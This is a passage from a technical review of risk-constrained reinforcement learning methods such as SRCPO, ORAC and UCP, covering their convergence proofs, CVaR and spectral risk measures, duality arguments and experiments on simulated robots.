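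The true figure should be higher still, because the proof leaves out a factor. It bounds the risk advantages as if they were ordinary cost advantages, but they also contain the slope of the penalty function, which is 4 for CVaR at α = 0.75. Kim, Cho and colleagues include this slope in an earlier lemma and then drop it. If costs can reach 1 per step, K has to be at least 4, and the number of updates rises to about 10¹⁵. The theorem keeps its form, but real training is much faster than such worst-case bounds suggest, so the bound can't be used to estimate how long to train a robot.

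### What the theorem means for CPO with neural networks

Kim, Cho and colleagues write that their result also shows that existing methods such as CPO, PCPO and P3O converge once the right weights have been found. Limits on average costs are indeed a special case, with g(x) = x, but the claim needs several qualifications for CPO.

The theorem covers a modified version of CPO, in which the multipliers have to stay below $h_k\lambda_{\max}$, a cap that shrinks to zero. When the cost in the two-parameter example is at its limit, CPO needs a multiplier of 1 to avoid raising the cost further. With $\lambda_{\max}=10$ and a step size of 0.01, the cap is 0.1, so the update moves in the direction (9, 10) instead of (0, 10). The cost then exceeds its limit, and later updates have to bring it back down. Because the cap shrinks, every method in the table becomes close to CRPO late in training, and they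 differ only in how they weight the broken limits. The modified version is guaranteed to reach the optimum, but it no longer keeps the policies nearly safe during training, which is what CPO was designed to do.

CPO also uses a trust region of fixed size, while the theorem requires steps that shrink and a policy that meets the limits with a margin. No such policy exists when costs can't be negative and the limit is zero. The theorem therefore doesn't contradict the example by Wagner and colleagues, in which CPO with a limit of zero never learns the best policy.

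Neural networks raise a more basic difficulty, because the proof assumes that an update can change the action probabilities in one state without affecting any other. A network uses the same parameters for all states, so making careful walking more likely after a stumble may also change how the robot walks when it hasn't stumbled. The update may then fail to bring the policy closer to the comparison policy, and the proof depends on this progress. Estimating the advantages adds further errors, which the theorem doesn't account for.

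The closest result for neural networks is another theorem by Xu and colleagues, about CRPO with limits on average costs. It covers softmax policies built on a two-layer network in which only the first layer is trained, and it allows for errors in the estimated values. The loss of reward and the constraint violations again shrink as $1/\sqrt T$, but an error remains that falls only as $m^{-1/8}$, where $m$ is the network's width, so halving it takes a network 256 times as wide. Theorem 5.2 makes it plausible that a similar proof would work for sub-risks, but Kim, Cho and colleagues prove convergence only for finite problems and leave the extension to future work.

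## Solving the outer problem, and the results on simulated robots

SRCPO's policy updates solve the inner problem for any fixed β. The outer problem is to find the β whose policy has the highest return. To find it, SRCPO learns a probability distribution over β, because a grid search takes too many training runs. Kim, Cho and colleagues also decided against following the slope of the return from some starting β. They could not confirm that the outer problem is convex, and if it isn't, such a search may stop at a local optimum.

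### A search that stops at the wrong β

Policies X and Y from the earlier example show that the outer problem can indeed be non-convex. X costs 10 in a tenth of episodes and nothing otherwise, Y always costs 4, and the limit on CVaR at α = 0.75 is 5. Suppose X has a return of 8 and Y a return of 10, and the agent may also choose between them at random before each episode. The best return within the sub-risk limit then depends on β:

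| β | Best allowed policy | Return |
|---|---|---|
| −0.33 | X | 8 |
| 0 | X in 11 of 12 episodes, Y in the other | 8.17 |
| 1.67 | X | 8 |
| Between 1.67 and 3.67 | None | – |
| 3.67 to 5 | Y | 10 |

A search that starts at β = 1 and follows the slope stops at β = 0, because the return falls on both sides of that point, and therefore never finds Y.

### The sampler and its score

The distribution over β is called the sampler. It starts out uncertain and should end up drawing only values of β whose policies are optimal. To compare values, SRCPO gives each one the score of its current policy,

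$$J(\pi;\beta)=J_R(\pi)-K\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(J_i(\pi;\beta_i)-d_i\big)^+ ,$$

which is the expected return minus K times the total amount by which the sub-risks exceed their limits. If K is large enough, the policy with the highest score for a given β is also the solution of the inner problem. This is the same exact-penalty result that P3O uses.

The score is also defined where the inner problem has no solution. At β = 3, X has a sub-risk of 5.8, so with K = 10 it scores 8 − 10 × 0.8 = 0, and Y scores −10. At β = 4, Y scores its full return of 10. The sampler can therefore learn that β = 4 is better than β = 3.

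Let φ be the sampler's parameters and $\xi_\varphi(\beta)$ the probability it gives to β. Its loss is the average score with the sign reversed, and the gradient of this loss is

$$\nabla_\varphi L=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\beta\sim\xi_\varphi}\big[J(\pi_\beta;\beta)\,\nabla_\varphi\log\xi_\varphi(\beta)\big].$$

This is a policy gradient for a one-step problem where the action is choosing β and the reward is the score. As in the inner problem, SRCPO multiplies the gradient by the pseudo-inverse of a Fisher matrix, in this case the sampler's.

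Kim, Cho and colleagues derive the loss as a cross-entropy between the sampler and a target distribution proportional to $e^{J}$. Minimising the loss moves all the sampler's probability to the highest score, so the sampler doesn't match the target, which leaves some probability on inferior values of β.

### Why the sampler finds the best β

Theorem 6.3 of the SRCPO paper states that the sampler converges to a distribution that draws only optimal values of β. The theorem assumes finitely many candidate values of β and a softmax sampler with a separate parameter for each. A natural-gradient step with step size h adds h times the score of β to the parameter for β, so the log-odds between two candidates change by h times the difference in their scores.

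Suppose the candidates are β = 0 and β = 4, they start with equal probability, and h = 0.01. The policy for β = 0 scores 8.17 from the start. The policy for β = 4 takes longer to learn, scoring 2 for the first 100 updates and 10 after that. By update 100, the probability of β = 4 has fallen to about 1 in 480. Its log odds then rise by 0.0183 per update, so the two candidates are equally probable again after about 337 more updates, and β = 4 is the more probable one from then on.

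The general proof works the same way. By the convergence theorem for the inner problem, the policy for each β approaches the optimum for that β. Eventually the best β outscores every inferior one by at least a fixed amount, so the accumulated difference grows without limit and the probability of every inferior value goes to zero. If several values are equally good, the sampler may divide its probability among them, which does no harm.

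One step of the proof needs more care, because the inner theorem assumes a policy that meets every limit with some margin, and none exists for values such as β = 3. At these values, every policy exceeds the limits by at least some fixed amount, so the conclusion should still hold if K is large enough to push every policy's score below the optimum.

A more important limitation is that the theorem's version of SRCPO updates the policy for every candidate β in every round. That is why β = 4 could recover in the example even though the sampler had almost ruled it out. But a grid search would train the same policies and could then pick the best, so the sampler saves no work in the setting of the theorem.

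### The practical algorithm

SRCPO saves work only when the sampler selects the values of β used for training. In the practical version, Algorithm 2 of the paper, one neural network represents all the policies and takes β as an extra input, so what it learns for one value of β carries over to similar values.

In each round, the algorithm first collects new episodes. For each episode, it draws β from the sampler, runs the policy with that β, and stores β and the episode as a pair in a replay buffer. It then draws stored pairs at random. For each pair, it updates the distributional critics, which also take β as an input, and calculates a policy gradient with the inner problem's update rule and a gradient for the sampler. At the end of the round, it averages the gradients over the pairs and updates the policy and the sampler once. After training, the user draws β from the sampler and runs the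 policy with that value.

The practical sampler is a truncated normal distribution, a bell curve cut off at zero and at the highest possible cost return. For CVaR, SRCPO draws one value for each constraint. For a smooth spectrum, it draws the gaps between successive entries of β, which keeps the entries in increasing order. SRCPO learns only the means of the bell curves. Kim, Cho and colleagues fix the standard deviation at 0.05 to reduce tuning.

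That is very narrow if costs can reach 1 per step and γ = 0.99, because β can then lie anywhere between 0 and 100. With so little spread, the sampler's update is close to an estimate of the slope of the score at the mean, and Kim, Cho and colleagues wanted to avoid following that slope. In the example with X and Y, a sampler centred on β = 1 would almost always draw values between 0.85 and 1.15, so it would drift towards 0, as a gradient search does, and miss Y.

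Algorithm 2 can remedy this by drawing β uniformly from the whole range in a fraction of episodes. Kim, Cho and colleagues set this fraction to zero in their experiments, again to reduce tuning, though they note that uniform draws could improve performance.

The practical sampler also draws each constraint's risk parameter independently, whereas the proof uses a separate parameter for every combination of risk parameters. Suppose one gait needs a low β for tilt and a high β for foot timing, and a better gait needs the reverse. An independent sampler can settle on either combination, but changing only one value gives a poor score, so if it settles on the worse gait first, it may stay there.

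### Updating the risk function without a search

Moghimi and Ku (2025), in *Risk-sensitive Actor-Critic with Static Spectral Risk Measures*, avoid the search. They say that SRCPO's way of learning the risk parameters can require a lot of computation. Their method, AC-SRM, maximises a spectral risk measure of the return and has no constraints.

Like QR-SRM, an earlier method by the same researchers, this method alternates between updating the risk function and improving the policy. The critic predicts the distribution of returns from the starting state, and a closed-form formula computes the best risk function from the quantiles of that distribution. The outer update therefore needs no sampler, no extra input to the policy and almost no computation.

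The drawback is a weaker guarantee. Moghimi and Ku prove that the objective never gets worse and that the policy gradient comes arbitrarily close to zero, but both can be true at a local optimum. As with QR-SRM, the alternation could leave an agent at X forever. SRCPO's theorem rules this out, although it could still happen with the practical sampler.

Their experiments don't include SRCPO, which solves a different problem, but they suggest that the base algorithm matters as much as the treatment of risk. In a simulated HIV treatment task, scores run from 0 for a random policy to 100 for an expert one. AC-SRM, which learns a stochastic policy, averaged 55 overall and 16 in the worst tenth of outcomes. A version of their method built on TD3, which learns a deterministic policy, averaged 100 and 54. DSAC, a distributional method used without any risk measure, averaged 81 and 28.

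### Six tasks and five baselines

Kim, Cho and colleagues tested SRCPO on six tasks. In the four from Safety Gymnasium, a point robot or a car has to reach a goal or press a particular button, and incurs a cost of 1 when it crosses a hazard or hits an obstacle. The other two are the walking tasks with limits on tilt, body height and foot timing. One uses a four-legged robot with 12 motors and the other a two-legged robot with 10, and the policy sets the motors' target positions 50 times a second.

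All limits applied to CVaR at α = 0.75. The threshold was 2.5 for the Safety Gymnasium, tilt and height costs, and 40 for the foot-timing cost. With γ = 0.99, these thresholds correspond to average costs per step of 0.025 and 0.4. Each method had five training runs per task.

The table lists the five baselines and their training times on the task where the point robot must reach a goal. SDPO is an earlier method with a distributional critic.

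| Method | How it estimates CVaR | Steps kept in replay buffer | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRCPO | With β, learned by the sampler | 100,000 | 9 h 52 min |
| CVaR-CPO | With β | 5,000 | 4 h 44 min |
| CPPO | With β | 5,000 | 6 h 17 min |
| SDPO | Average of the CVaRs of separate states | 5,000 | 6 h 51 min |
| SDAC | Mean and standard deviation | 100,000 | 8 h 46 min |
| WCSAC, quantile version | Average of the CVaRs of separate states | 1,000,000 | 14 h 18 min |

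SRCPO took only 12% longer than SDAC, its closest relative, so the sampler adds far less time than a grid search would.

On all six tasks, SRCPO had the highest reward of the methods that kept the average cost below the threshold. WCSAC had a higher reward on the Safety Gymnasium tasks but exceeded the threshold. Kim, Cho and colleagues attribute the excess cost to WCSAC averaging the risks of separate states, which understates the overall risk.

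The margins are hard to judge because the results appear only as learning curves, without a table of final values. The shaded bands around the curves are misleadingly narrow because they show only half a standard deviation for the walking robots and a fifth of one for Safety Gymnasium.

### Did the CVaR limits hold?

The learning curves show the average cost per step, but the limits applied to the worst quarter of episodes. If a method's average is above the threshold, its CVaR must be too, apart from small differences due to discounting, so it is fair to exclude WCSAC. But a method can break the CVaR limit even when its average is below the threshold. For example, a policy with an average of 0.02 could have all its costs in the worst quarter of episodes, where the average would then be 0.08, more than three times the limit.

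Later tests suggest that some policies, but not most, meet the limit on average cost while breaking it on CVaR. Hou and colleagues found this in 18 of their 175 trained policies. The gap between the two measures can be larger on navigation tasks. In one of Tetteh and Fleming's tests, where a point robot had to push a box, a policy with an average cost of 20 had an average of 204 in its worst tenth of episodes. Their limit was 25 over 1,000 steps, or 0.025 per step, the same as Kim, Cho and colleagues used.

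SRCPO may well have met its CVaR limits, since it trained on them directly and its baselines had the same targets. But the paper doesn't include a table of the final policies' CVaR values, which would have shown whether it did.

### Does the optimality guarantee explain the results?

Kim, Cho and colleagues write that the results are likely because SRCPO is the only method with a guarantee of optimality. They add that walking robots at first fall over and incur high costs, so other methods easily get stuck in local optima.

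This is a weak explanation, because the guarantee doesn't cover the tested algorithm. The theorems assume finitely many states and values of β, and a policy update for every β. They also assume that the state includes past costs, but the tested policies and critics didn't receive those costs. No experiment isolates the effect of the sampler, for example by comparing it with a fixed β or with a β set to the current quantile.

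Other differences between the methods could account for some of the gains. SRCPO reuses experience from the last 100,000 steps, while CVaR-CPO, CPPO and SDPO keep only 5,000. SDAC is the fairest comparison because it has the same buffer, batch size, trust region and number of quantiles as SRCPO. It differs mainly in its risk estimate, which often exceeds the true CVaR, as it does for the erratic policy. A method with a more accurate estimate can take more of the risk the limit allows and earn more reward, even if both methods end up in local optima.

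### CVaR, power and Wang measures

SRCPO can also be trained with other risk measures. Kim, Cho and colleagues compared CVaR, the power spectrum and the Wang measure on the point-robot goal task, with three risk levels each and five runs per level. The Wang measure comes from insurance pricing and has the weight function

$$\sigma(u)=\frac{\phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(u)-\alpha\big)}{\phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(u)\big)}=e^{\alpha\,\Phi^{-1}(u)-\alpha^2/2},$$

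where φ and Φ are again the standard normal density and distribution function. The weight grows without limit as u approaches 1, so SRCPO's theory doesn't cover the exact measure. A staircase approximation is bounded and makes it usable.

The staircases had five steps. The power spectrum at α = 0.75 is 4u³, so the exact weight rises to 4. The top step of its staircase has a height of 3.42 and covers the worst 11% of outcomes. For the erratic policy, the staircase gives a risk of 13.7 instead of 15.1.

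With all three measures, a higher risk level led to lower costs and less reward. Kim, Cho and colleagues then picked levels at which the average costs were similar and ran the trained policies for 500 episodes. The gap between the median cost and the 99th percentile was widest with CVaR. This fits the definitions, since the other two measures put more weight on the very worst episodes. The comparison is the paper's most direct evidence about the tails of the cost distribution, although it comes from one task and only five of the 500 episodes lie beyond the 99th percentile.

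### Testing part of SRCPO inside another algorithm

In 2025, McCarthy and colleagues tested one of SRCPO's ideas within WCSAC. They suspected that WCSAC often breaks its limits because its CVaR estimate is nonlinear. They replaced that estimate with SRCPO's form, an expectation that depends on β, and learned β with a sampler like SRCPO's. They kept the rest of WCSAC, including its learned Lagrange multiplier and soft actor-critic updates.

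The modified estimate also applies the penalty to the critic's prediction of future cost, without adding the cost already incurred. In the middle of an episode, β therefore no longer marks where the tail of the total cost begins.

The tests used shortened versions of two Safety Gymnasium tasks, with a limit of 10 on CVaR at α = 0.5 (the average over the worst half of episodes). ORAC, in the last row, is McCarthy and colleagues' own method and uses the same modified estimate. It had ten training runs per task, while the other methods had five.

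| Method | PointGoal1: return | PointGoal1: CVaR | PointButton1: return | PointButton1: CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WCSAC, original estimate | 34.9 | 14.3 | 16.2 | 25.8 |
| WCSAC, estimate with β | 33.9 | 9.0 | 14.6 | 13.0 |
| ORAC, estimate with β | 34.2 | 8.9 | 13.9 | 9.6 |

The new estimate cut the tail cost by 37% on one task and by half on the other, while slightly lowering the return. Unlike the SRCPO experiments, this comparison measures CVaR directly, and it is good evidence that the form with β is useful in practice.

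The modified version failed in a third environment, GuardedMaze, where the agent has to cross a small grid to reach a goal. A short path usually has a cost of 2, but this rises to 20 if a hidden guard is present, which happens in 10% or 15% of episodes. A longer path always has a cost of 4. The limit on CVaR at α = 0.95 is 5, so the long path is the best safe choice. WCSAC with the new estimate never found it, and McCarthy and colleagues went back to the original estimate for this task.

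They attribute the failure to extra difficulties in optimisation. The choice of β may be one of them. At α = 0.95, each unit of cost beyond β is multiplied by 20, so the long path has a sub-risk of 23 at β = 3 and 13.5 at β = 3.5. It meets the limit only if β is between about 3.95 and 5, a range that a narrow sampler could easily miss.

### Agents that are too cautious to explore

GuardedMaze also exposed a problem unrelated to β. Even with its original estimate, WCSAC often took neither path. McCarthy and colleagues think the agent overestimates the cost of the long path early on, then avoids it and never collects the experience that would correct the error. SRCPO's convergence theorem doesn't address this problem, because it assumes exact gradients even for actions the agent has hardly tried.

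Their remedy, ORAC (optimistic risk-averse actor-critic), trains several critics for the reward and the cost. While collecting experience, it shifts each action in the direction that would be best if the reward were at the high end of the critics' estimates and the tail cost at the low end. The shift is more optimistic where the critics' estimates differ more, which encourages the agent to explore there. The user deploys a separate policy trained without this optimism.

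With a guard in 15% of episodes, ORAC found the long path in all ten training runs and WCSAC in six. With a guard in 10%, ORAC found it in eight and WCSAC in three. A Lagrangian method with a limit on average cost took the short path every time.

The gains were smaller elsewhere. At α = 0.75 on PointButton1, ORAC had a return of 11.2 and a CVaR of 12.7, compared with 10.1 and 11.4 for WCSAC with the same estimate. Both CVaRs exceeded the limit of 10. In CityLearn, a simulator in which the agent manages a building's energy through random power cuts, ORAC's return was about 8% better than WCSAC's at nearly the same tail cost, and both methods met the limit. ORAC doesn't guarantee safety during training, and its optimism probably makes some risky actions more likely.

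Tetteh and Fleming built a controller based on ORAC, with a quantile critic, optimistic exploration and a fixed multiplier. In three of four locomotion tasks, it kept the worst tenth of episodes within budget in every training run. Without optimistic exploration, it still did so on HalfCheetah and Hopper, and its return on Hopper was higher. Too little exploration is therefore a problem only on some tasks.

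On four navigation tasks, the same controller never met the cost limit of 25. The average cost of the worst tenth of episodes was between 204 and 468. When Tetteh and Fleming varied the number of hazards in PointGoal1, the return stayed near 27 with one, four or eight hazards, while the cost of the worst tenth rose from 41 to 82 to 177. With 16 hazards, the return fell to 6.8 and the cost rose to 397. Each setting had only one training run, but the results suggest that performance on navigation tasks depends heavily on how crowded the map is.

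### Evidence from 2026 on the missing ablation

Tetteh and Fleming's comparison does not include SRCPO. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) cites SRCPO, but its main experiments compare the paper's own method, UCP, with older methods such as Lagrangian versions of PPO and soft actor-critic. The paper is still relevant because UCP uses almost the same constraint as SRCPO.

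UCP limits the expected amount by which an episode's cost exceeds a budget b,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(G_C-b)^+\big]\le\text{a small tolerance}.$$

This is SRCPO's inner problem for CVaR with β set to b. The designer chooses the budget, so there is no outer problem. UCP trains one policy on randomly drawn budgets, much as SRCPO trains one policy on many values of β. The user can change the budget after training. UCP finds the policy with a learned Lagrange multiplier and has no convergence proof.

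Moghimi and Ávila Pires also ran the kind of ablation that the SRCPO paper lacks. The table shows three versions on CarGoal1, each trained only for a budget of 25, with five runs per version.

| Constraint | Past cost in the state | Return | Average cost | Episodes over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | No | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29% |
| Average cost | Yes | 36.8 | 21.1 | 33% |
| Excess over budget | Yes | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% |

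Adding the past cost to the state made little difference on its own, whereas changing the constraint almost eliminated episodes over budget but reduced the return by 18%. The full version of UCP, trained on random budgets, had a return of 33.3 and exceeded the budget in 9% of episodes. The SRCPO experiments used a tail constraint without past cost in the state. The ablation didn't test that combination, so how much SRCPO lost by leaving out the past cost is still unknown.

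Adding the running total the way SRCPO's theory prescribes might not have helped. SRCPO divides the total by γ at every step, so with γ = 0.99 a cost of 1 at the start of an episode grows to about 23,000 after 1,000 steps. A version of UCP that used this kind of discounted total performed much worse than all the others. Moghimi and Ávila Pires suggest that the large range of values makes learning harder, and use an undiscounted sum instead.

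They also tested UCP with three separate constraints on CarGoal2, where a car has to avoid hazards, avoid touching vases and avoid knocking them into motion. With all three budgets at zero, the return was −0.3. Raising only the hazard budget to 25 increased it to 2.4, and raising only the budget for moving vases increased it to 6.6. Raising both increased it to 13.3, more than the two separate gains combined would give. A designer who relaxes one limit at a time could therefore underestimate how much the limits together reduce the return.

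## A partial Lagrangian around a standard learning algorithm

SRCPO needs its own rule for updating the policy, whereas the method in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025) uses an ordinary learning algorithm such as PPO. The method modifies the reward at each step and adjusts the risk parameters and Lagrange multipliers between rounds of learning. The paper also proves that, under certain conditions, replacing the limits with penalties doesn't change the best achievable value. However, the limits apply to the risk of single steps, not of whole episodes.

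### Optimised certainty equivalents

An optimised certainty equivalent (OCE) of a random cost Z is

$$\rho(Z)=\min_{\beta}\Big\{\beta+\mathbb{E}\big[g(Z-\beta)\big]\Big\},$$

where the designer fixes the function g in advance. It must be convex, never decrease, equal 0 at 0 and have a slope of 1 there (if g has a kink at 0, the slopes on either side must lie on either side of 1). One can think of β as an amount paid now with certainty, and of g as the charge for whatever cost remains.

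With $g(x)=x^+/(1-\alpha)$, this is Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for CVaR. With $g(x)=(e^{kx}-1)/k$, the minimum is the entropic risk, $\frac1k\log\mathbb{E}[e^{kZ}]$, which rises steeply with rare large costs. *A Reductions Approach to Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) also counts Markowitz's mean-variance criterion in this family.

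OCEs and spectral risk measures overlap, but neither family contains the other. The average of CVaR at α = 0.5 and at α = 0.75 is a spectral measure, but it needs two risk parameters and an OCE has only one. The entropic risk isn't spectral, because doubling every cost more than doubles it. Lee and colleagues present their method for CVaR and state that the results hold for OCEs in general. (They write t for the risk parameter and use β for the size of the tail.)

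### Risk per step and risk per episode

Suppose we draw one step of an episode at random, choosing step t with probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^t$, so early steps are more likely. The distribution of states and actions at that step is the policy's occupancy measure. Lee and colleagues apply the OCE to the cost of this step. Per-step CVaR at α = 0.75 is therefore the average cost of the worst quarter of steps, pooled across all episodes.

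This measure ignores how the costs are spread over episodes. Under a scattered policy, every step costs 1 with probability 0.1, independently of the others. Under a concentrated policy, one episode in ten costs 1 at every step and the rest cost nothing. A randomly chosen step costs 1 with probability 0.1 in both cases. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.75, the figures are:

| Policy | Per-step CVaR | Average cost return | CVaR of the cost return |
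|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | 0.4 | 10 | About 13 |
| Concentrated | 0.4 | 10 | 40 |

A per-step limit still gives some protection against bad episodes. *Algorithms for Reward-based Coherent Risk Measures in Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Bonetti, 2022) proves that the CVaR of the whole return is never worse than the per-step CVaR divided by 1 − γ. The concentrated policy reaches this bound, since 0.4/0.01 = 40. To keep the CVaR of the cost return below d, a designer can therefore limit the per-step CVaR to (1 − γ)d.

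That can be very strict. The robot's tilt threshold of 2.5 becomes 0.025 per step. Because the tilt cost is always 0 or 1, the worst quarter of steps averages 0.025 only if the robot leans in about 0.6% of all steps, whereas a threshold of 2.5 on the average cost return allows 2.5%. For costs of 0 or 1, per-step CVaR is just the average cost multiplied by 4 (up to a maximum of 1), so a limit on it differs from a tighter limit on the average cost only when costs vary in size.

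Which notion suits a task depends on when the harm counts. Bisi, Sabbioni and colleagues (2019) give an example from finance in *Risk-Averse Trust Region Optimization for Reward-Volatility Reduction*. A long-term investor may care only about the result at the end of the year, but a bank that reviews its positions daily needs steady daily results. They also describe two routes through a small deterministic problem, both with a total return of zero. The variance of the rewards along one route is 100 times that of the other, but the variance of the return is zero for both, so a measure based on the return does not distinguish them.

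A per-step limit makes sense for a robot's speed, force or temperature, where a single excess can do damage. A per-episode limit is better for harm that accumulates, such as wear or a radiation dose, and for designers who care how badly the worst runs go. For tasks that continue indefinitely without episodes, where the aim is to maximise the average reward, *Burning RED* (2024) treats CVaR as naturally a property of the per-step reward.

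Per-step risk is also easier to optimise, because the penalty for a step depends only on that step's cost. The state doesn't need a running total, whereas Wang and colleagues have to enlarge the state because they apply OCEs to the whole return. But an agent with a per-step limit has no reason to compensate for past costs, so after a stumble the robot can walk just as fast as it would from the same pose in any other episode.

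Lee and colleagues argue that per-step risk also protects against harm in the distant future. As α approaches 1, the measure approaches the highest cost that can occur at any step, however late. But this requires an α very close to 1. With γ = 0.99, step 500 has a weight of about 0.00007, so a single bad step there barely affects the worst 30%, the tail they use in their experiments.

### Three levels

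For each cost, the method replaces the cost c of a step with

$$h_i(c,\beta_i)=\beta_i+\frac{(c-\beta_i)^+}{1-\alpha_i}.$$

With $d_i$ now standing for a per-step threshold, the problem becomes

$$\max_{\beta}\ \min_{\lambda\ge0}\ \max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Big(r_t-\sum_i\lambda_i\big(h_i(c_{i,t},\beta_i)-d_i\big)\Big)\Big].$$

The outermost level sets the risk parameters, the middle level sets the multipliers, and the innermost level uses an ordinary algorithm to search for the policy with the highest modified reward. Suppose α = 0.75, β = 2, λ = 0.5 and the threshold is 3. For a step with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, h is 2 and the modified reward is 1 − 0.5 × (2 − 3) = 1.5. If the cost is 4 instead, h is 10 and the modified reward is −2.5. The designer can also replace the expected reward with an OCE, which has its own risk parameter.

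### When penalties can replace limits

A solver like PPO searches for a policy with the multipliers fixed. In the constrained problem, the policy is chosen first, and the multipliers then penalise any violation without limit. Choosing the multipliers first can never give a lower value, but it may give a higher one that no safe policy can reach. The difference between the two values is the duality gap, and strong duality means that this gap is zero.

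*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves strong duality for problems with limits on average costs. The proof assumes bounded rewards and costs, and Slater's condition, which requires at least one policy that meets every limit with some margin.

In their proof, they examine how the best return changes with the cost limit. Suppose the best return is 6 when the limit on average cost is 2, and 10 when the limit is 6. An agent that tosses a fair coin before each episode to choose between the two best policies has an average cost of 4 and an average return of 8. A single policy can achieve the same cost and return without the coin, because the average of two occupancy measures is the occupancy measure of some policy. The best return at a limit of 4 is therefore at least 8.

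The same reasoning works for any two limits, so the curve of the best return against the limit is concave. At any point inside its range, a straight line touches the curve and never passes below it. The slope of this line is the right multiplier λ. With this λ, no policy scores higher than the best safe policy, because the penalty for a policy's extra cost is at least as large as its gain in return. Slater's condition keeps the limit away from the edge of the range, where the slope could be infinite. The appendix of *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) gives a similar proof, also based on occupancy measures.

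The result nearly holds for neural networks that are flexible enough. Paternain and colleagues show that if a network can match every policy's action probabilities to within ε, the loss is at most a multiple of ε/(1 − γ). With rewards and costs of at most 1, multipliers that add up to 3, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the loss is at most 0.4, when the maximum possible return is 100. They acknowledge that most networks in use don't have this flexibility, because they output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of the action distribution.

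They also tested the theory in a small grid world with a short unsafe bridge and a longer safe route. With an exact solver, the gap almost disappeared. It shrank more slowly with a single policy-gradient step per round, and it grew when the policy had to treat groups of neighbouring cells alike.

Lee and colleagues extend the theorem for average costs to CVaR. Once β is fixed, h is an ordinary bounded cost that depends only on the current state and action, so the theorem applies directly as long as some policy meets the modified limits with a margin.

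### Why β has to stay outside

The Lagrangian is "partial" because we swap the order of optimisation only for the policy and the multipliers. The following example shows what can go wrong if we also move β into the inner problem.

At every step, a robot in a single state can walk carefully, with no reward and no cost, or fast, with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The per-step CVaR at α = 0.75 must not exceed 0.5. If the robot walks fast in a fraction p of steps, its CVaR is 4p, up to a maximum of 1. It can therefore walk fast in at most one step out of eight, so its best average reward is 0.125.

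With β = 0, a fast step has a modified cost of 4. At λ = 0.25, the modified reward is 0.125, the correct value, for both a fast step (1 − 0.25 × 3.5) and a careful one (0.25 × 0.5).

Now suppose each policy can choose its own β after λ is fixed. Walking fast all the time has a CVaR of 1 and scores 1 − 0.5λ, while walking carefully all the time scores 0.5λ. The best multiplier, λ = 1, still gives a value of 0.5, four times the most any safe policy can achieve. The gap arises because a mixture of two policies can have a higher CVaR than the average of their CVaRs, as in the earlier coin-toss examples.

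Lee and colleagues list as an open problem whether "full strong duality" holds unconditionally. If this means that the order of optimisation can be swapped between the multipliers and both the policy and β, then strong duality fails in the example, even though careful walking meets the limit with a margin.

*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) describes a similar gap for limits that must hold under the worst of several models of the environment. There too, part of the constraint can change with the policy, because which model is worst can depend on the policy. With only one model, the gap is zero.

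### The extra condition on β

Lee and colleagues need Slater's condition at the best β to get from a fixed β back to the original problem. They assume that the best β belongs to a convex set of more than one point, and that some policy meets the modified limits with a margin at every point of this set. The three-level problem, restricted to that set, then has the same value as the original problem. In the robot example, the best β is 0. Careful walking has a modified cost of β for β between 0 and 0.5, so the range from 0 to 0.4 satisfies the assumption.

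Without this assumption, the three-level problem gives only an approximate solution. Its value at some β may be higher than any safe policy can achieve, which could lead the search to the wrong β, and there may be no finite best multiplier. When there are finitely many states and actions, linear programming duality closes the gap even without a margin, so the danger is mainly in continuous problems. In practice, nobody knows the set in advance. Lee and colleagues suggest searching over all values of β from a reasonable starting guess.

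### How strong is the criticism of earlier Lagrangians?

Lee and colleagues write that earlier work that constrained the risk of the whole return, such as that of Chow and colleagues, did not show a meaningful relation between the Lagrangian and the original problem. The criticism is fair up to a point, since Chow and colleagues prove only local convergence.

But the improvement seems to come mainly from the order of the three levels, not from the per-step measure, which mainly makes the method simpler. SRCPO's inner problem, which concerns whole episodes, also has limits only on averages, so essentially the same duality argument should work there.

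### The algorithm

Each iteration of Algorithm 1 in the paper has three stages:

1. The solver trains a policy on the modified reward for the current β and λ.
2. The agent runs this policy for a batch of episodes and estimates how the Lagrangian changes with β and λ.
3. Each λ and each β moves by the same rules as in Chow and colleagues' method, applied to steps (weighted by the discount) instead of episodes. Both stay within fixed bounds.

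At the end, the algorithm picks a policy at random from all its iterations. This is common in theoretical work, but the chosen policy can exceed the risk limit. In the one-state example with β held at 0, an exact solver returns a policy that always walks fast when λ is below 0.25 and one that always walks carefully when λ is above it. A fast round raises λ seven times as much as a careful round lowers it, so one round in eight is fast. Over many random draws, the frequency of fast walking is exactly right. But the user deploys a single policy, and with probability one eighth that policy always walks fast and has a CVaR of twice the limit. PPO changes its policy gradually and may well settle closer to the right mixture, but strong duality doesn't guarantee this.

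### What the convergence theorem covers

Bonetti's thesis and Bisi and Restelli's *Risk-averse optimization of reward-based coherent risk measures* (2023) had already reduced optimising per-step CVaR to a series of ordinary learning problems, but without constraints. According to Lee and colleagues, the earlier method also needs exact solutions to these problems. Their own theorem allows an imperfect solver, provided that, for every β and λ, the gradients estimated from the solver's policy differ by at most δ from those of an optimal policy.

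Even with one episode per iteration, the algorithm then reaches an approximate stationary point, a value of β near which small changes bring almost no improvement. The remaining error has one part that shrinks with more iterations and another proportional to the square root of δ, so making the solver 100 times more accurate reduces the second part only by a factor of 10. When the gradient estimates are noisy, halving the first part can take 256 times as many iterations, each with its own call to the solver.

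A stationary point may be only a local optimum, as in the example with policies X and Y. SRCPO's sampler avoids this problem in theory. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the returned policy meets its limits.

Another assumption is that the solver's best value changes smoothly with β and λ. In the one-state example, this value has a kink at λ = 0.25, where the multiplier has to settle. Lee and colleagues consider the assumption mild and suggest adding small random shifts to β and λ when it fails. The shifts smooth the kink, but smaller shifts leave a sharper bend, and the bound on the number of iterations grows with the cube of that sharpness.

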